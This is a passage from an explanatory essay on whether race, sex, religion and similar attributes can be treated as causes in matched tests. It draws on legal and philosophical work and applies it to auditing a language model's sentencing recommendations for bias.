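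A researcher might send a man and a woman to job interviews in identical skirts. Only their sex differs, but the employer sees a conventionally dressed woman and an unconventionally dressed man. If the man does worse, the employer may be penalising him for being a man or for breaking dress norms.

The justices in *Bostock* disagreed over the same ambiguity. An employer had fired a man for being gay. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, who would have kept her job, and found sex discrimination. The dissenting justices compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired, and found none. An auditor who swaps the sex in a sentencing file containing "he lives with his wife" must make the same choice, because the woman in the swapped version could live with a wife or a husband.

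### What a decision-maker perceives

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, apply the objection to Greiner and Rubin's solution. They imagine a society that believes in witches, where a woman moves her lips and waves a small stick. Onlookers see a witch casting a spell if she has warts and a pointed hat, and a woman talking to herself if she doesn't. A researcher who varied only the hat and warts would keep her movements the same but change what the onlookers thought she was doing.

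They argue that identical case files can differ in the same way. A prosecutor who knows that Black Americans face a higher lifetime risk of arrest may find a clean record more surprising in a Black suspect's file than in a white suspect's. If both arrests took place in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, the white suspect is the surprising one. Matching the facts in the two files therefore makes the suspects differ in how surprising those facts are.

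Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use this argument to reinterpret a 2022 study by Johann Gaebler and colleagues, which found that prosecutors charged Black and white suspects at similar rates when their charges, previous arrests and other recorded facts matched. The study concluded that perceived race had limited effects on charging in the jurisdiction it examined. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the result shows equal treatment only if prosecutors ought to give the same record the same weight for both groups. If a fair prosecutor would discount arrests that resulted from discriminatory policing, even a higher charging rate for white suspects would not necessarily show discrimination against them.

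An auditor can look for this kind of effect in a language model. Suppose the burglary file with the 14-month and 16-month sentences mentions two recent trips abroad, and the auditor also tests the file without them:

| | No trips mentioned | Two trips abroad |
|---|---|---|
| "He is Christian" | 14 months | 14 months |
| "He is Muslim" | 14 months | 16 months |

The Muslim label and the foreign trips together add two months to the sentence, though neither lengthens it alone. Statisticians would call this an interaction between two causes. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject that description for race, because they think a fact in a file has no separate meaning until the reader knows whom it concerns. The disagreement matters little for this audit, because on either account the trips lengthen a Muslim's sentence but not a Christian's, and nothing about burglary justifies the difference. An auditor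 who tested only files without foreign travel would have missed the effect.

### Which alternative world

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, apply these objections to computer science, especially to counterfactual fairness, which requires a model to make the same prediction for a person as it would if they belonged to another group. They consider three views of race. If race is a biological trait, changing it in a model makes sense, but they regard that view as scientifically outdated. If races do not exist, there is nothing to change. If race is a social construction, they doubt that anyone can vary it as a separate property. They also reject Kusner and colleagues' suggestion that experiments can vary the perception of race instead, because people disagree about what that perception is.

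This argument is weaker against a label-swapping test than against a full causal model of someone's life. A constructivist can accept that the word "Muslim" lengthens the prison sentence an AI system recommends, and an auditor can measure the increase without a complete theory of religion.

Kasirzadeh and Smart's other argument is that nobody has a single correct measure of similarity between possible worlds. Philosophers commonly judge a claim such as "if Nora had not been Latina, she would have been admitted" by considering the possible worlds where she is not Latina that are most similar to the real one. Different measures of similarity can give different answers.

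"If the defendant had not been Muslim" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the clerk typed "Christian", that the defendant left Islam last year, or that his parents raised him as a Christian, in which case he may have had a different school, different neighbours and fewer encounters with the police. A label swap tests only the first of these. Kasirzadeh and Smart do not rule out counterfactual tests, but they want designers to state what they take the category to be, whom they consulted about it, what they kept fixed and why.

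### Changing the signal instead of the person

Weinberger defends matched tests without claiming that anyone can change a person's race. A test involves a category (race), a signal of that category (a name) and an outcome (a job interview). Outside the experiment, the signal reliably indicates the category. The experimenter changes only the signal, setting it to what it would be if the person belonged to another group, and then observes the outcome.

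Weinberger compares this to testing whether buyers pay more for authentic paintings. A researcher can't turn a forgery into an original, but could list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. Society decides how much authenticity is worth, but a painting's authenticity is still distinct from its certificate. Similarly, race can be a social construction and still be distinct from the names and clothes that reveal it. On this view, giving an islander a cape and stick is a good test of whether people treat Royals differently.

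A test can also study the effect of perceived race without changing a label. In 2006 Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway compared the racial disparity in police traffic stops by day and by night, assuming that officers cannot see a driver's race in the dark. The comparison varies what officers can see without changing any driver's race. If the disparity is larger by day, officers are probably using race to choose whom to stop.

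Weinberger admits that the method fails when a decision-maker receives too many signals at once. After the 2016 US presidential debates, academics staged a play in which a man performed Hillary Clinton's part and a woman performed Donald Trump's, with the same words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton more than the original, and some wondered why he smiled so much. This might mean that viewers had not penalised Clinton for being a woman, or that people interpret a smile differently on a man. A researcher who changed the smile would also have to consider the voice, the posture and everything else that people interpret according to sex, and there is no obvious limit to that list.

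A written burglary file contains far fewer signals, so the label swap for religion is one of the easier cases. But the signal has to work the same way in real files as in the test. If a court's files never state a defendant's religion but often include defendants' names and letters from religious leaders, the auditor should test those cues rather than the sentence "He is Muslim", which would not appear in those files.

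The method also cannot settle how to separate race from class, because an experimenter who chooses a name to signal race has already assumed an answer. Weinberger leaves that question mainly to historians and sociologists, but thinks the law cannot stop treating race as a cause. Employers are generally free to reject applicants they dislike, so a ban on racial discrimination requires some way to distinguish rejection because of race from rejection out of personal dislike.

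### Race as a higher-level description

Mossé and colleagues worry that Weinberger's defence works only if names, education and social position merely signal race, which many constructivists deny. They offer a solution that allows them to be part of race.

The starting example is a bird trained to peck at anything red. A detailed causal model includes particular shades, such as crimson, scarlet, cyan and turquoise, while a simpler model includes only red and blue. A rule called an alignment assigns each shade to a colour. The simpler model is causally consistent with the detailed one if every change from a red shade to a blue shade has the same effect on the bird. If so, the bird pecked because the object was red, even though any red object must also be a particular shade of red.

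On this account, race is like red, and the combinations of ancestry, appearance and social position that make someone Black or white are like shades of red. Changing a person's race always means changing some of these underlying facts. This would break the modularity rule if race and the underlying facts were in the same diagram, but Mossé and colleagues put them in separate models.

Their approach gives an auditor something to check. This invented example shows how three changes to a burglary file affect the sentences from two models:

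| Change to the file | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "Christian" to "Muslim" | +2.0 months | +2.0 months |
| "David Clarke" to "Mohammed Khan" | +1.8 months | 0 |
| Volunteers at a church, to volunteers at a mosque | +2.1 months | −1.5 months |

In Model A the three changes have nearly the same effect, so the auditor can reasonably say that being Muslim adds about two months. In Model B the average is about 0.2 months, which describes none of the three results, so the auditor should report the cues separately instead of giving one figure for being Muslim. Tonneau and colleagues' findings on race look more like Model B. The zero for the name needs a further check because the model may not have associated it with religion.

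Mossé and colleagues say a matched test needs two assumptions. One is causal consistency, and the other is that the test compares people whom it is morally relevant to compare. For example, two identical résumés under the names Greg and Jamal might describe a typical white applicant and an unusual Black one. The comparison is still useful if those two people deserve the same treatment. But an auditor who wants to conclude that there is no discrimination has to consider every relevant comparison, including those between typical members of each group. Mossé and colleagues show that race can be a cause, but they do not claim that existing audits meet either assumption. Each audit still has to establish that it measured the effect of race.

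They also reinterpret Kohler-Hausmann's constitutive explanations as answers to a different causal question, which is whether this defendant would have received a shorter sentence if being Muslim had a different meaning in society. A label swap can address only whether he would have received one if he were not Muslim. For a language model, an auditor might approach the question about social meaning by training another copy on text without hostile associations between Islam and crime, although choosing that text would be difficult.

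### Attributes that change during a life

Holland's objection is much weaker for wealth, nationality and religion than for ethnicity, because adults can change all three.

Wealth is the easiest to treat as a cause, because researchers could in principle give £5,000 to randomly chosen defendants before sentencing without changing their childhoods or criminal records. Class is harder to change because it also includes education, accent, occupation and the way other people treat someone, which extra money does not immediately change. People's perceptions of class and race are also hard to separate. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite an experiment in which people were more likely to categorise a person as white in high-status clothes and as Black in low-status ones. An auditor who changes a defendant's job might therefore also change the ethnicity that a model infers.

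A person's nationality can change in a day, when a government grants citizenship, while their past stays the same. Kohler-Hausmann's kind of objection still applies, because citizenship consists largely of legal rights, including the right to stay in the country. In the burglary test that compared a British and a Canadian defendant, the auditor could state that both had a permanent right to remain, which would hold part of nationality itself constant. Mossé and colleagues' approach allows this, because an experimenter can have a moral reason to hold part of a category constant. Here the reason is to test whether the model treats foreigners worse without a legal reason to do so.

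Religion falls in between. A man who converts to Islam at 30 has the same criminal record he had at 29, so it makes sense to ask how a court would treat him before and after. Real conversions are still a poor experiment, because converts differ from other people and a judge may be suspicious of a defendant who converts shortly before sentencing.

People can convert to Islam, which answers Holland's objection, but they cannot control what others take "Muslim" to mean, and many people treat it as a sign of descent. If the model associates "Muslim" with Pakistani or Arab origin, the extra two months may partly reflect ethnicity. The auditor can test this by stating in both files that the defendant is white. If the difference disappears, it probably came more from implied ethnicity than from belief.

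### Equal risks of error

Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2024), in *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness*, ask whether an attribute causes some people to face a higher risk of a wrong decision. They focus on criminal trials. Their principle, causal equal protection, requires that an innocent person's risk of conviction not depend on a protected attribute or on another socially important one, such as class. For a member of group a, this risk is:

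risk(a) = P(convicted | do(group = a), do(innocent))

A court meets the standard if the risk of a false positive is the same for every group. The "do" means setting a person's group in a causal model, instead of selecting people who already belong to it. Without the "do", the standard would only require equal false positive rates across groups.

The difference matters when two traits are correlated but neither causes the other. Suppose courts treat youth as evidence of guilt in violent crimes. In one county Muslims are younger than Christians on average, and in another they are older, because of different patterns of migration and work. Innocent Muslims are then convicted more often than innocent Christians in the first county and less often in the second. A group comparison would find bias against Muslims in the first county and against Christians in the second. Under causal equal protection,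 there is no religious bias in either, because a defendant's religion affects neither their age nor the verdict, though the courts may still be unfair to young people.

The principle also covers proxies, which a label swap misses. If discrimination in hiring lowers the incomes of an ethnic minority, and a court treats low income as evidence of guilt, belonging to that minority raises an innocent person's risk of conviction. But the principle allows fingerprints left by the offender as evidence, even if poverty caused by discrimination led the offender to commit the crime. This is because setting the defendant's status to "innocent" excludes any effect the attribute has on conviction by making guilt more likely.

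In some cases the principle requires a court to use the attribute. Suppose segregated housing means that Muslims live closer to high-crime areas, so witnesses mistakenly identify 4% of innocent Muslim defendants and 2% of innocent Christian ones. If the court convicts half of the defendants they identify, the risk of wrongful conviction is 2% for innocent Muslims and 1% for innocent Christians. Di Bello and colleagues would allow the court to give such testimony less weight against Muslims. If it convicted only a quarter of identified Muslims, the risk would be 1% for both groups. The court would then fail a label swap, as the amended score in Daniel's town did.

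This correction creates a disparity among guilty defendants, which the formula for innocent defendants does not capture. If witnesses identify 80% of guilty defendants in both groups, the court would convict 40% of guilty Christians but only 20% of guilty Muslims. A court that relies on this testimony alone can equalise both kinds of error only by convicting no one.

Causal equal protection does not directly apply to the model that gives Muslims two extra months, because sentencing has no true outcome comparable to guilt or innocence. An auditor would first have to define the correct sentence.

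The formula also assumes that someone can set the attribute in a causal model, which Kohler-Hausmann disputes. Di Bello and colleagues answer her objection only briefly. They suggest representing race by the strength of the connections between evidence, guilt and verdict, instead of as a separate node in the diagram. Changing race would then mean changing how the whole system works for a group, but they leave the details to another paper.
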